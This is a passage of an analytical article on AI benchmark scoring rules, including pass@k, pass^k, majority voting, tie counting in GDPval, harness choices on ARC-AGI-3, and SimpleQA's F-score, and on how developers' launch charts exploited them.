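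Chen and colleagues showed that the shortcut gives scores that are too low on average. If a model's true success rate is 30%, its true pass@5 is 83.2%. The shortcut gives exactly that when three of ten attempts pass, but one fewer pass lowers the score more than one extra pass raises it. Over many ten-attempt tests, the shortcut averages about 76%. With 200 attempts per test, the average rises to about 82.8%, so a developer could improve its score just by sampling more. The correct formula averages 83.2% in both cases because it takes the mean over every possible group of k attempts, and each group is a fair trial.

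### How the number of attempts changes the ranking

Pass^k, the opposite of pass@k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. With one attempt, the two are equal. As k grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level, and pass^k can only fall or stay level.

How fast pass@k and pass^k diverge as k grows depends on how a model's successes are spread over the tasks. Suppose an erratic model solves each task half the time, while a steady model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

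| Scoring rule | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 60% |
| pass@2 | 75% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 60% |
| pass^8 | 0.4% | 60% |

The steady model scores higher with one attempt and lower with two. With eight attempts, the erratic model looks nearly perfect if one success is enough and nearly useless if all eight must succeed. A developer who wants the most impressive number would choose pass@k with a large k, and a developer with an erratic model would gain the most from that choice.

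### Why one attempt became the usual rule

Most headline scores nevertheless now use pass@1. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) lists pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 as common metrics for HumanEval, but charts the progress of leading models by pass@1. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) also describe k = 1 as the most common choice, with values such as 16 or 64 used to test the upper limit of a model's ability.

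Cost is one likely reason. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a different paper with a similar title, points out that 10 or 20 short functions are cheap to generate, while a coding agent may make dozens of tool calls in a single run. It adds that an engineer doesn't run an agent fifty times on a task and keep the best result. Comparability is another, since developers who report pass@1 don't have to agree on a value of k.

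If developers had cared only about publicity, they would have favored large values of k, at least while models often failed on the first try. Once models solved most HumanEval problems on the first try, pass@1 was high enough to announce, and a large k would have pushed every leading model close to 100%. Developers then lost little by reporting pass@1. Some still used extra attempts in other ways, such as taking a majority vote over 64 answers.

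Researchers still use larger values of k when they want to know what a model can solve given many attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@32 because its training method is meant to make models explore more varied solutions. A method could succeed at this without improving the average attempt, and pass@1 would not show it.

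### A reliability metric from a seller of agents

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a benchmark built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. In the benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle or change a flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and edits database records, and must follow a written company policy. It succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its replies contain the information the customer needed. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

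Yao and colleagues thought pass@k suited finding solutions that tests can verify, but they wanted to measure the consistency of agents that deal with customers. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, their estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k). For eight successes in ten runs and k = 3, that is 56/120, or 0.467. Schmid's popular explainer, *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, uses (c/n)^k instead, which gives 0.512. This shortcut overstates reliability on average because it can count the same successful run more than once.

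The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on an average run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others much less often. It was much more consistent than the erratic model in the table, though still far from fully consistent.

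Some of the inconsistency came from outside the agent. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so the customer's wording introduced much of the variation. Real customers vary too, but a simulated one can also make mistakes that count against the agent. Some tasks were also faulty. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a Princeton University project that evaluates agents, warns of known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Ambiguous tasks lower scores more under pass^k. A faultless agent that passes an ambiguous task half the time loses half the credit for that task under pass@1 and almost all of it under pass^8.

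Karthik Narasimhan, a co-author of τ-bench and Sierra's head of research, explained the motive in VentureBeat's *Sierra's new benchmark reveals how well AI agents perform at real work*. He said existing benchmarks reported average performance and didn't measure reliability. Sierra may also have had a commercial motive, since a test on which general-purpose models look unreliable could help it sell the engineering needed to make them dependable. But the stated reason is convincing on its own, and Sierra published the code so that others could run the test.

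Even so, Yao and colleagues kept the average success rate as their main metric for comparing agents. Less than a year after the release, Sierra reported that model cards from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discussed pass^k. In the same post, Sierra measured the best models' progress by pass^1, which had exceeded 80% in retail, and predicted that AI laboratories would "tout" higher scores. Sierra later added tasks in which agents had to search for information before acting. According to ZenML, leading models more than doubled their pass^4 on these but still failed about 60% of the tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, also gives pass@1 first, then divides pass^3 by pass@1 to show how much of the average success is repeatable. That ratio would be 0.25 for the erratic model and 1 for the steady one.

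The testing company Artificial Analysis has also kept mostly to single attempts. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which covers version 5.0.1 of its index, it generally uses pass@1 and averages the results when it runs a benchmark more than once. It uses pass^5 for one test outside the index, AA-AnalystAgent, in which agents write Python code to complete 80 tasks.

Cost doesn't fully explain this choice. Artificial Analysis already runs two of the index's nine evaluations five times per task, so it could publish pass^5 for those without more runs. A statistical reason not to is that, with only five runs, a single failure takes a task's pass^5 from 1 to 0, while the average uses the information from all five. A company that publishes one combined number also has reason to avoid mixing averages with a much stricter metric.

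### What buyers need to know

Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even as accuracy rose.

Companies that sell monitoring and testing tools also emphasize pass^k. In *How to Build an Agent Evaluation Framework for Production AI*, the software company Splunk tells readers that their customers experience pass^k. It cites Agent S3, an agent that operates a computer. With GPT-5, Agent S3 reached about 78% on pass@10 but only about 36% on pass^10, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for roughly 42% of the tasks.

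Splunk's claim is too strong, though. If 1,000 customers each make one request, the expected share who get good service is pass@1, not pass^k. The erratic model would serve 500 of them well and the steady model 600, provided the requests resemble the benchmark. Something like pass^k applies only to a customer who makes the same request repeatedly and needs it to work every time.

Consistency also makes failures predictable for a buyer. The steady model always fails on the same 40% of tasks, so a company could find those tasks in testing and send them to human staff. It couldn't do this with the erratic model. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction when they object to mean success rates. One of their metrics is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The erratic model scores 0 and the steady model scores 1. A model that failed every task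 would also score 1, so a buyer needs this metric alongside accuracy.

### Criticisms and proposed replacements

The most basic objection to pass@k is that, given enough attempts, it counts lucky guesses as solved problems. Dragoi and colleagues raise it in a debate about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Models trained this way usually beat the original model on one attempt, but the original often overtakes them when k is very large. Some researchers concluded that the training narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

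Dragoi and colleagues reply that numerical answers are easy to guess by chance. One set of probability problems had only 30 different answers, and the original model solved every problem when it had 8,192 attempts at each. Random guessing among those 30 answers would solve a given problem within 100 attempts about 97% of the time. Guessing is also a problem on multiple-choice tests, but unlimited retries make it worse. It matters less for HumanEval, since a random program is unlikely to pass several tests.

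Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. The erratic model covers 100% of problems up to τ = 0.5 and none above that, while the steady model covers 60% at every positive τ. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). The weights are equal when k = 1, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weights shift towards low reliability. The weighted average of τ is 1/(k + 1), or about 1% for pass@100. The same calculation for pass^k gives weights of kτ^(k − 1), which shift towards high reliability as k grows, with an average τ of 89% at k = 8.

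The choice of τ can change the ranking of real models. On a set of integration problems, a training method called GRPO came first by pass@1 and by Cover@0.2. At τ = 0.8 it fell to third, with 48.7% against 56.3% for the leading method, KL-Cov. The full curve is more informative than any single pass@k figure, but estimating it takes many attempts per problem, and it doesn't give the single number that Wei considers critical for a benchmark's success.

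Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, object to pass@k on statistical grounds. They treat the success rate on each question as unknown and, in the simplest case, start by assuming that all rates are equally likely. After c successes in n attempts, the estimate for a question is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so three successes in ten give 0.33. This always ranks models in the same order as pass@1, but it also provides a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability. They advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap, which would be useful because few benchmarks report uncertainty.

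Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models 80 times on four sets of competition math problems, and measured how many runs each rule needed before its ranking settled on the one given by average accuracy over all 80 runs. On one set, their method needed about 44 runs on average and the pass@k rules nearly 70. On two others, the pass@k rankings often never settled on it. But pass@k doesn't measure average accuracy, and the two can disagree however many runs there are, as they do for the erratic and steady models. The experiment shows that pass@k is a poor way to estimate a pass@1 ranking, which is a narrower criticism than the paper's title suggests.

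Jiang and colleagues describe a clear misuse of the pass@k formula that sets n to the number of unit tests run on a single submission and c to the number passed. A program that passes four of ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes two of five gets 1.000, although neither program works. They write that this error occurs in current practice, but they demonstrate it only in their own CodeBench, largely on synthetic data, and don't identify a public leaderboard that makes it.

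Their replacement, "reliability@k", is the original formula with n as the number of independent runs. This corrects the mistake, but the new name is misleading because one success in k attempts is still enough. An agent that succeeds in one of eight runs gets a reliability@5 of 0.625. A buyer who mistook that for the chance of a single run succeeding would expect five times the actual success rate.

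### When something can pick the good attempt

The best defence of pass@k is that some users can generate many attempts and keep the one that works. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, as summarised by hapticpaper, treats pass@k as reasonable where retries are acceptable and pass^k as more important for agents that deal with users directly.

Codex's gains from repeated sampling depended largely on having a checker. On HumanEval, Codex-S solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100, but only because the benchmark's own tests identified the correct samples. Choosing the sample with the highest average probability per token, without using the tests, raised the score to 44.5%, a gain about one-sixth as large. Chen and colleagues recognized that autocomplete tools face this problem, since they usually have no tests to run and should show the user only one suggestion.

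Codex's results on APPS, a collection of coding-contest problems, supported the use of pass@k much more strongly. Each problem comes with three worked examples that can be used to test a program. On the introductory problems, Codex solved 4.1% with one sample and 25.0% if any of 1,000 samples counted. With only one submission, chosen from those of the 1,000 that passed the three examples, it solved 22.8%. Testing against the examples, which any contestant could do, thus achieved almost 90% of the gain, and pass@1000 was close to what a user could achieve with one submission.

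A high pass@k is therefore useful to a buyer who has a checker about as strict as the benchmark's, can run the attempts, and can discard the failures without harm. Mathematical proofs checked by software can meet these conditions, as can code if the buyer only needs it to pass a good set of unit tests. Customer service usually doesn't meet them. Yao and colleagues note that a real agent has only one chance to serve the user. An agent that cancels the wrong flight may not be able to get the seat back.

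## Launch charts: Gemini Ultra, Grok 3 and GDPval

Some benchmarks supply questions and an answer key but don't specify how a model may arrive at its answers. A developer preparing a launch can then choose how many examples to put in the prompt, how many times the model tries each question, and how to pick a final answer when the tries disagree. The developer also chooses which of its rivals' scores to publish alongside its own.

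### Gemini Ultra and the 90% line

Google announced its Gemini models on December 6, 2023, about nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote that the largest model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and its makers estimated expert performance at 89.8%. Google's product page listed the 90.0% beside 86.4% for GPT-4, with a footnote that "evaluations of previous SOTA [state-of-the-art] models use different prompting techniques".

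GPT-4 scored 86.4% with a simple prompt that shows the model five questions with their answers and then asks the test question. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report by Google's Gemini team, describes the more elaborate method behind Gemini's 90.0%. The model answers each question 32 times, writing out a chain of reasoning each time. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the shared answer counts. Otherwise, the procedure discards them all and uses the answer to which the model gives the highest probability without any written reasoning. Google set the cutoff for "enough" on a separate batch of validation questions.

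The technical report has results for both models under both methods.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of reasoning with a cutoff | 90.04% | 87.29% |

Google measured GPT-4's 87.29% score through OpenAI's paid API in November 2023. On its product page, Google compared Gemini's score from the second row with GPT-4's score from the first.

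Comparing scores from different methods helped Gemini less than critics suggested at the time. The product page showed Gemini leading GPT-4 by 3.6 points, and its lead was still about 2.8 points when both models used the more elaborate method. Leaving out the five-example comparison mattered more, because Gemini trailed by 2.7 points when both used that simpler method. Readers could learn from the footnote that the methods differed, but not that GPT-4 led under the simpler one.

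The cutoff accounts for most of Gemini's gain. According to the technical report, a plain vote over 32 chains of reasoning raised Gemini Ultra's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%, and adding the cutoff raised it to 90.0%. The full method raised GPT-4's score from 84.2% to 87.3%, about half Gemini's gain. Without the full method, Google could not have announced that a model had scored higher than the human experts.

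Pichai and Hassabis justified the method on its merits, calling it a "new benchmark approach" that lets Gemini think more carefully about difficult questions. Reasoning before answering has since become normal for leading models. Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher, pointed out that the technical report contained the fair comparison, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* The Decoder found the same table but noted that Google had not put it "on the big stage".

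Google didn't always pick the most flattering rule. Its page listed HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which GPT-4 beat Gemini by 95.3% to 87.8%. On MMMU, a test with images, the technical report gives Gemini 59.4% for a single attempt and 62.4% for a vote over 32, and Google used the lower figure in its launch post. Either score beat GPT-4's 56.8%, however, whereas Gemini needed the elaborate method to lead on MMLU. Two tests are too few to establish a policy, but publicity pressure explains the MMLU headline better than compute savings or statistics do. Thirty-two chains of reasoning take far more compute than one short answer, and the method appeared together with the model that did well on it.

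### Microsoft's six hundredths of a point

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, replied the following week. Its researchers had already built Medprompt, a prompting strategy for medical exam questions, and *Steering at the Frontier* applied it to all of MMLU. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five model calls per question and 89.56% with 20. The team then added simpler prompts and a procedure for choosing between the two sets of answers, based partly on GPT-4's confidence in each candidate. With this version, Medprompt+, GPT-4 scored 90.10%, compared with Gemini Ultra's 90.04%.

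MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the difference is roughly eight questions. Each score has a standard error of about a quarter of a point, four times the gap. Medprompt+ also used confidence values that OpenAI's customers could not yet get, so outsiders could not repeat the result when Microsoft published it.

In *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that Microsoft could not try Medprompt+ on Gemini Ultra because it had no access to the model. This made a fair comparison impossible, and Lambert called the numbers "marketing, not science". That is right about Microsoft, but Lambert is too harsh in saying the same of Google, which could test GPT-4 and did. Google's problem was which of the results it advertised.

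Microsoft's post also contains a less famous table of results with plain prompts, where the gaps are much larger. GPT-4 solved 68.42% of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 87.8% of HumanEval, compared with 52.9% and 67% in Google's table. The GPT-4 version listed in Microsoft's MMLU chart dates from November 2023, while the 67% was OpenAI's own older figure, so a newer model may explain part of the difference and different prompts may explain the rest. A developer that copies a rival's published score can therefore understate the rival by 20 points without changing any scoring rule.

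### Majority voting and Grok 3

Google used a variant of majority voting, which is also called consensus and written as cons@64 when there are 64 attempts. The model answers the same question many times, and its most common answer becomes the final one. Unlike pass@k, voting doesn't require anyone to identify the right attempt, so a user could do the same at 64 times the cost.

Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote over 64 attempts is right about 95% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 5% of the time. When the wrong answers are scattered, a 40% success rate is usually enough for the right answer to win the vote. As the number of attempts grows, the voted score approaches the share of questions on which the model's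 most common answer is right.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, suits this method well. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can be spread across many values.

In February 2025, Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of AIME 2025 results. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025), Grok 3 scored 93.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini 90.8%, with each answer chosen by a vote over 64 attempts. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, the rival model in the chart, scored 86.6% without voting. On single attempts, xAI reported 77.3% for Grok 3 and 82% for Grok 3 mini, both below o3-mini-high.

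Voting also moved xAI's flagship ahead of its mini model, raising the flagship's score by 16 points and the mini model's by about nine. A company launching a flagship would naturally prefer the chart with voting. The contest is also very short, so the lead of 93.3% over 86.6% amounts to one question on a 15-question paper, or two across both of the year's papers.

OpenAI employees complained that xAI had left out the voted score for o3-mini-high. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered that OpenAI had published charts just as misleading, as Growthyweb's *Did xAI Mislead People About Grok 3's Performance?* (2025) reports. The defense is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's charts usually compared its own models with one another. Such a chart can exaggerate a company's improvement, but it doesn't put the company ahead of a competitor. Unfair charts from OpenAI also wouldn't make an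 unfair chart from xAI acceptable.

Grok 3 presumably did score 93.3% when given 64 attempts and a vote among its answers. But readers couldn't tell from the chart whether it was better than o3-mini-high, because the chart left out o3-mini-high's score under the same conditions.

### Counting ties as successes: GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work. Its 1,320 tasks, drawn from 44 occupations, include building a spreadsheet or a sales presentation. Expert judges compare the model's work with an experienced professional's. Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had the best result at release, 47.6%, according to the explainer *GDPVAL* (2025).

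OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) opens with the claim that the new model "outperforms industry professionals". Its table lists GDPval first, with a score of 70.9% labelled "wins or ties". An appendix to the post breaks the figure down.

| Result on GDPval | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
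| Ties (the difference) | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Score with no ties allowed | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking clearly beat the professionals on just under half of the tasks and lost on 29.1%, so "outperforms" is defensible. But the choice of scoring rule has a large effect on how fast OpenAI appears to be progressing. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the headline metric rose by 32 points and clear wins rose by 14, so more than half of the advertised improvement consists of additional ties. Counting ties also reduces the expensive Pro version's lead over Thinking from ten points on clear wins to three on the headline metric.

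OpenAI does not explain in its post why a tie counts as a success, but there is a decent argument for it. OpenAI says the model costs less than 1% of what a professional does, so a buyer benefits even if the model's work is only equally good. On that view, what matters is how often the model's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When ties are included, 50% doesn't mark equality, though readers tend to assume it does. Two equally skilled workers who tied on 21.1% of tasks would each "beat or tie" the other on about 61%. GPT-5.2 Thinking was ten points above that mark and 21 points above 50%. Equality is 50% in the version with no ties allowed, which apparently comes from judges who had to pick a side. Its results are close to those from giving half credit for each tie, which would put GPT-5.2 Thinking at 60.4%. OpenAI published the no-ties result, but in the appendix.

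Other people also leave out the ties when they repeat the result. *GDPVAL* calls Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% a "win rate", although that figure included ties too.

OpenAI has since stopped leading with GDPval. Its September 2026 post *GPT-6 Astra* highlights 98% on a set of advanced mathematics problems, 100% on a hacking benchmark and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI released no GDPval result for the model.

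### ARC Prize puts a price beside the score

A benchmark's maintainer can respond to selective charts by publishing more numbers itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of visual puzzles, began publishing costs after it tested OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. At OpenAI's direction, it ran the model at two compute settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists scores of 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing power.

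The foundation now estimates that the cheaper run cost $26 per task and the other $4,560, while a person would do a task for about $5. The more expensive run scored about 12 points higher, but its 87.5% score alone didn't show the extra cost. ARC Prize accepted only the 75.7% score for its public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 spending limit, and made efficiency "a required metric" for reported results.

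The prices were unreliable. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted on the day of the announcement that the cost of the larger run was undisclosed. ARC Prize later estimated it at around $3,000 per task and then, in spring 2025, at possibly ten times that, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. ARC Prize settled on the present $4,560 by applying the price of a related model, o3-pro.

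Publishing the cost of each result also gave developers something new to advertise. OpenAI announced in its GPT-5.2 post that the Pro version had beaten o3's score at roughly one 390th of the cost, which implies about $12 per task. Using the $30,000 estimate, OpenAI could have claimed a 2,500-fold reduction for the same result. Even so, advertising a lower cost is more useful to buyers than advertising a higher score achieved at any cost, because it gives developers a reason to make models cheaper to run.

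ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, builds efficiency into the score itself. Its tasks are small games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the credit for each completed level as

(human actions / AI actions)².

If a typical first-time human player needs 10 actions, an AI that also needs 10 earns full credit, one that needs 20 earns a quarter, and one that needs 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can earn at most 10/15 of the points, or 66.7%.

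ARC Prize softened this rule in the spring of 2026. The human baseline had been the second-best player on each level, and who that was could depend on one lucky early choice. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* changed the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level to 115%, so that a fast level could make up for a slow one. Scores rose by about half a point for both people and AI systems. ARC Prize gave its reasons along with the size of the effect, which makes it hard to suspect a hidden motive.

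The formula counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them, so a model can reason for any length of time without losing points. A spending limit has to restrict the reasoning instead. The foundation's ARC Prize Verified policy caps spending at $10,000 per run and calculates costs from public prices, so developers can't use their own internal prices. The limit for its prize competition was far lower. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page mentions $50 of computing for 120 tasks.

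### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Even when a benchmark counts moves and dollars, scores can depend on the harness, the software that passes a model the state of the game and relays its moves. The harness also determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize runs every company's models in the same standard harness, which lets them carry forward notes they choose to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. With OpenAI's own harness, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

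That complaint had merit, because developers who build on OpenAI's models can use the same settings. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's own memory features, at a cost of $18,817. Both runs cost more than the policy's $10,000 cap.

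ARC Prize published results under a rule that a large developer preferred after the developer objected to another, which looks like adoption pressure. But it kept the standard result and labels the two separately, on the ground that they measure different things. Both are useful, since the standard harness compares models under equal conditions and the adapter measures a model together with its maker's software.

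OpenAI's launch post led with Astra's score of 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW, compared that number with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. If Sol's score tripled with the better settings, as OpenAI had found in its own tests, it would be about 23% against Astra's 99.9%. Astra leads by a wide margin in both comparisons, so the mix-up exaggerated its lead without changing the order. The adapter still contributed a great deal to Astra's score. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

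*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, again only with the adapter.

### What a footnote can repair

Readers can check a chart when the company publishes the figures behind it. Critics found Gemini's five-example score within days because Google had included it in the technical report, and readers can calculate the ties from figures lower in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 post. Without the technical report, Gemini's critics would have had only suspicions.

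A footnote about unequal test methods helps only if it leads readers to the missing score. Readers who see "different prompting techniques" know to be careful, but not which way the comparison is skewed or by how much. Even a perfectly clear label on Grok 3's 64-attempt bars would have left the comparison useless, because xAI gave no voted score for its rival. Both charts needed another bar showing the missing score. Some industry consortia go further and forbid their members to publish unequal comparisons.

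Footnotes also get lost when people copy the headline metric, and TNW's experience suggests that even specialist reporters leave out the label. ARC Prize had clearly labeled its two harnesses, but the labels made little difference to the comparison that spread. A developer who knows this can meet every demand for transparency and still benefit from the misunderstanding. So where a company puts its like-for-like figure matters almost as much as whether it publishes one.

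Not every launch uses that freedom. In August 2026, xAI introduced Grok 4.6 with a table comparing four models on ten benchmarks. *The table was honest* (2026), an Onyx Digital Intelligence blog post whose author had expected a marketing exercise, found that competitors had the best score on seven of the ten. xAI said in a footnote that it used the best available score for each rival, whoever had published it. The scores may still come from different setups, but this choice favored xAI's rivals.

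## Credit for saying "I don't know": SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and open rubrics

Gemini Ultra and Grok 3 gained points from extra attempts at each question. A model can also gain points by guessing when it doesn't know the answer, because accuracy scores abstentions and wrong answers alike as zero. SimpleQA, from OpenAI, counts wrong answers and abstentions separately, and Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, records models' stated confidence. But developers and leaderboards have mostly quoted accuracy from both benchmarks. Since 2025, a group of researchers, mostly from OpenAI, has argued that this focus on accuracy helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence.

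### Three grades and an F-score

In late 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that they kept a question only if two people had independently given the same answer and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. A ChatGPT model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged, for example if a response names the wrong soccer player and adds "I think".

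According to the paper, an ideal model answers as many questions as it can and leaves the ones it isn't confident about. Measuring that takes two figures, the share of all questions answered correctly (accuracy) and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model could get 100% on the latter by answering one easy question and declining the rest. The paper's first author is the same Jason Wei who calls a single-number metric "critical", and the paper duly offers one. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, a kind of average that stays close to the lower one. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted, it comes to

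F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets only 19% of all questions right scores about the same if 80% of its attempted answers are correct.

The table shows five of the paper's eight models, with all figures in percent. The last column subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which applies an error penalty of L = 1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Score at L = 1 |
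|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by nine points on accuracy but by only three on the F-score. Deducting more than about 0.38 of a correct answer's value for each wrong answer would put Claude ahead.

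### When guessing pays under the F-score

The F-score discourages some guesses, though fewer than it seems to. Suppose a test has N questions and a model attempts A of them. Since c + i = A and c + i + n = N, the formula becomes

F = 2c / (N + A).

Now take one more question, on which the model has probability p of being right. Answering it adds 1 to the denominator for certain and 2p to the numerator on average. The expected score goes up if

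(2c + 2p) / (N + A + 1) > 2c / (N + A).

Multiplying out leaves p > c / (N + A), and the right-hand side is half the current F-score. Guessing therefore pays when

p > F/2.

Wei and colleagues warn that a model should always guess when it is at least 50% sure, a point they credit to Adam Kalai, then a colleague at OpenAI. This is true but understates the problem, because 50% is the highest the threshold for guessing can be. The threshold is half the model's F-score, which can't exceed 100%, and for GPT-4o it was about 19%.

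The threshold also rises with the model's score, so the F-score discourages guessing least for the weakest models. Suppose a strong model knows 40 of 100 answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers only those 40, its F-score is 57%. If it also guesses on the remaining 60, it gets 12 more right, but its F-score falls to 52%. A weak model that knows only ten answers, with the same 20% chance on the others, raises its F-score from 18% to 28% by guessing on all of them. At an F-score of 40%, the threshold is 20%, the same as on the old SAT, which deducted a quarter point for each wrong answer.

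Wei and colleagues describe a fixed penalty for wrong answers as the version without a loophole, but they hesitate because someone has to pick a "somewhat arbitrary" value for it. Another possible reason to hesitate is that, with a penalty of 1, Claude 3 Haiku beats GPT-4o in their table despite answering only one question in twenty correctly. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score zero and beat all eight models in the paper, whereas under the F-score it would come last. A maintainer who wants people to take a leaderboard seriously could reasonably prefer the F-score for that reason, even if it lets weak models guess.

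### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, when leading models were already scoring over 90% on older tests such as MMLU. It has 2,500 expert-level questions. Most require a short exact answer, and about a quarter are multiple choice. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports both accuracy and calibration error. The prompt asks each model for an answer and its confidence in it, from 0% to 100%. A well-calibrated model is right on half of the questions where it gives 50% confidence.

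Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and each group's average confidence is compared with its share of right answers. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap. A model that claimed 90% confidence every time and got 10% right would have an error of 80 points. The eight models in the paper did about that badly, with accuracy from 2.7% to 13.4% and calibration errors from 73% to 89%.

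Part of that comes from how the organizers collected the questions. A question went to human reviewers only if the leading models of the time had answered it wrong or, if it was multiple choice, had done worse than chance on average. A model that is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence would still report 80% on a set of questions it had already got wrong, but almost none of its answers would be right. The calibration error is therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how overconfident any of them is in ordinary use.

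Calibration error also works poorly as a score to optimize. A model that gets 5% of the questions right can bring its error to zero by claiming 5% confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always claims 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error, while a model that is always right and always claims 0% has the worst possible one. These are decent reasons to put accuracy first on this benchmark, but not to leave calibration out.

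### How two measures became one

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA by Google researchers, keeps the F-score. The researchers cut the test to 1,000 questions, corrected wrong answers and removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also changed the grader's instructions so that a response listing several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted.

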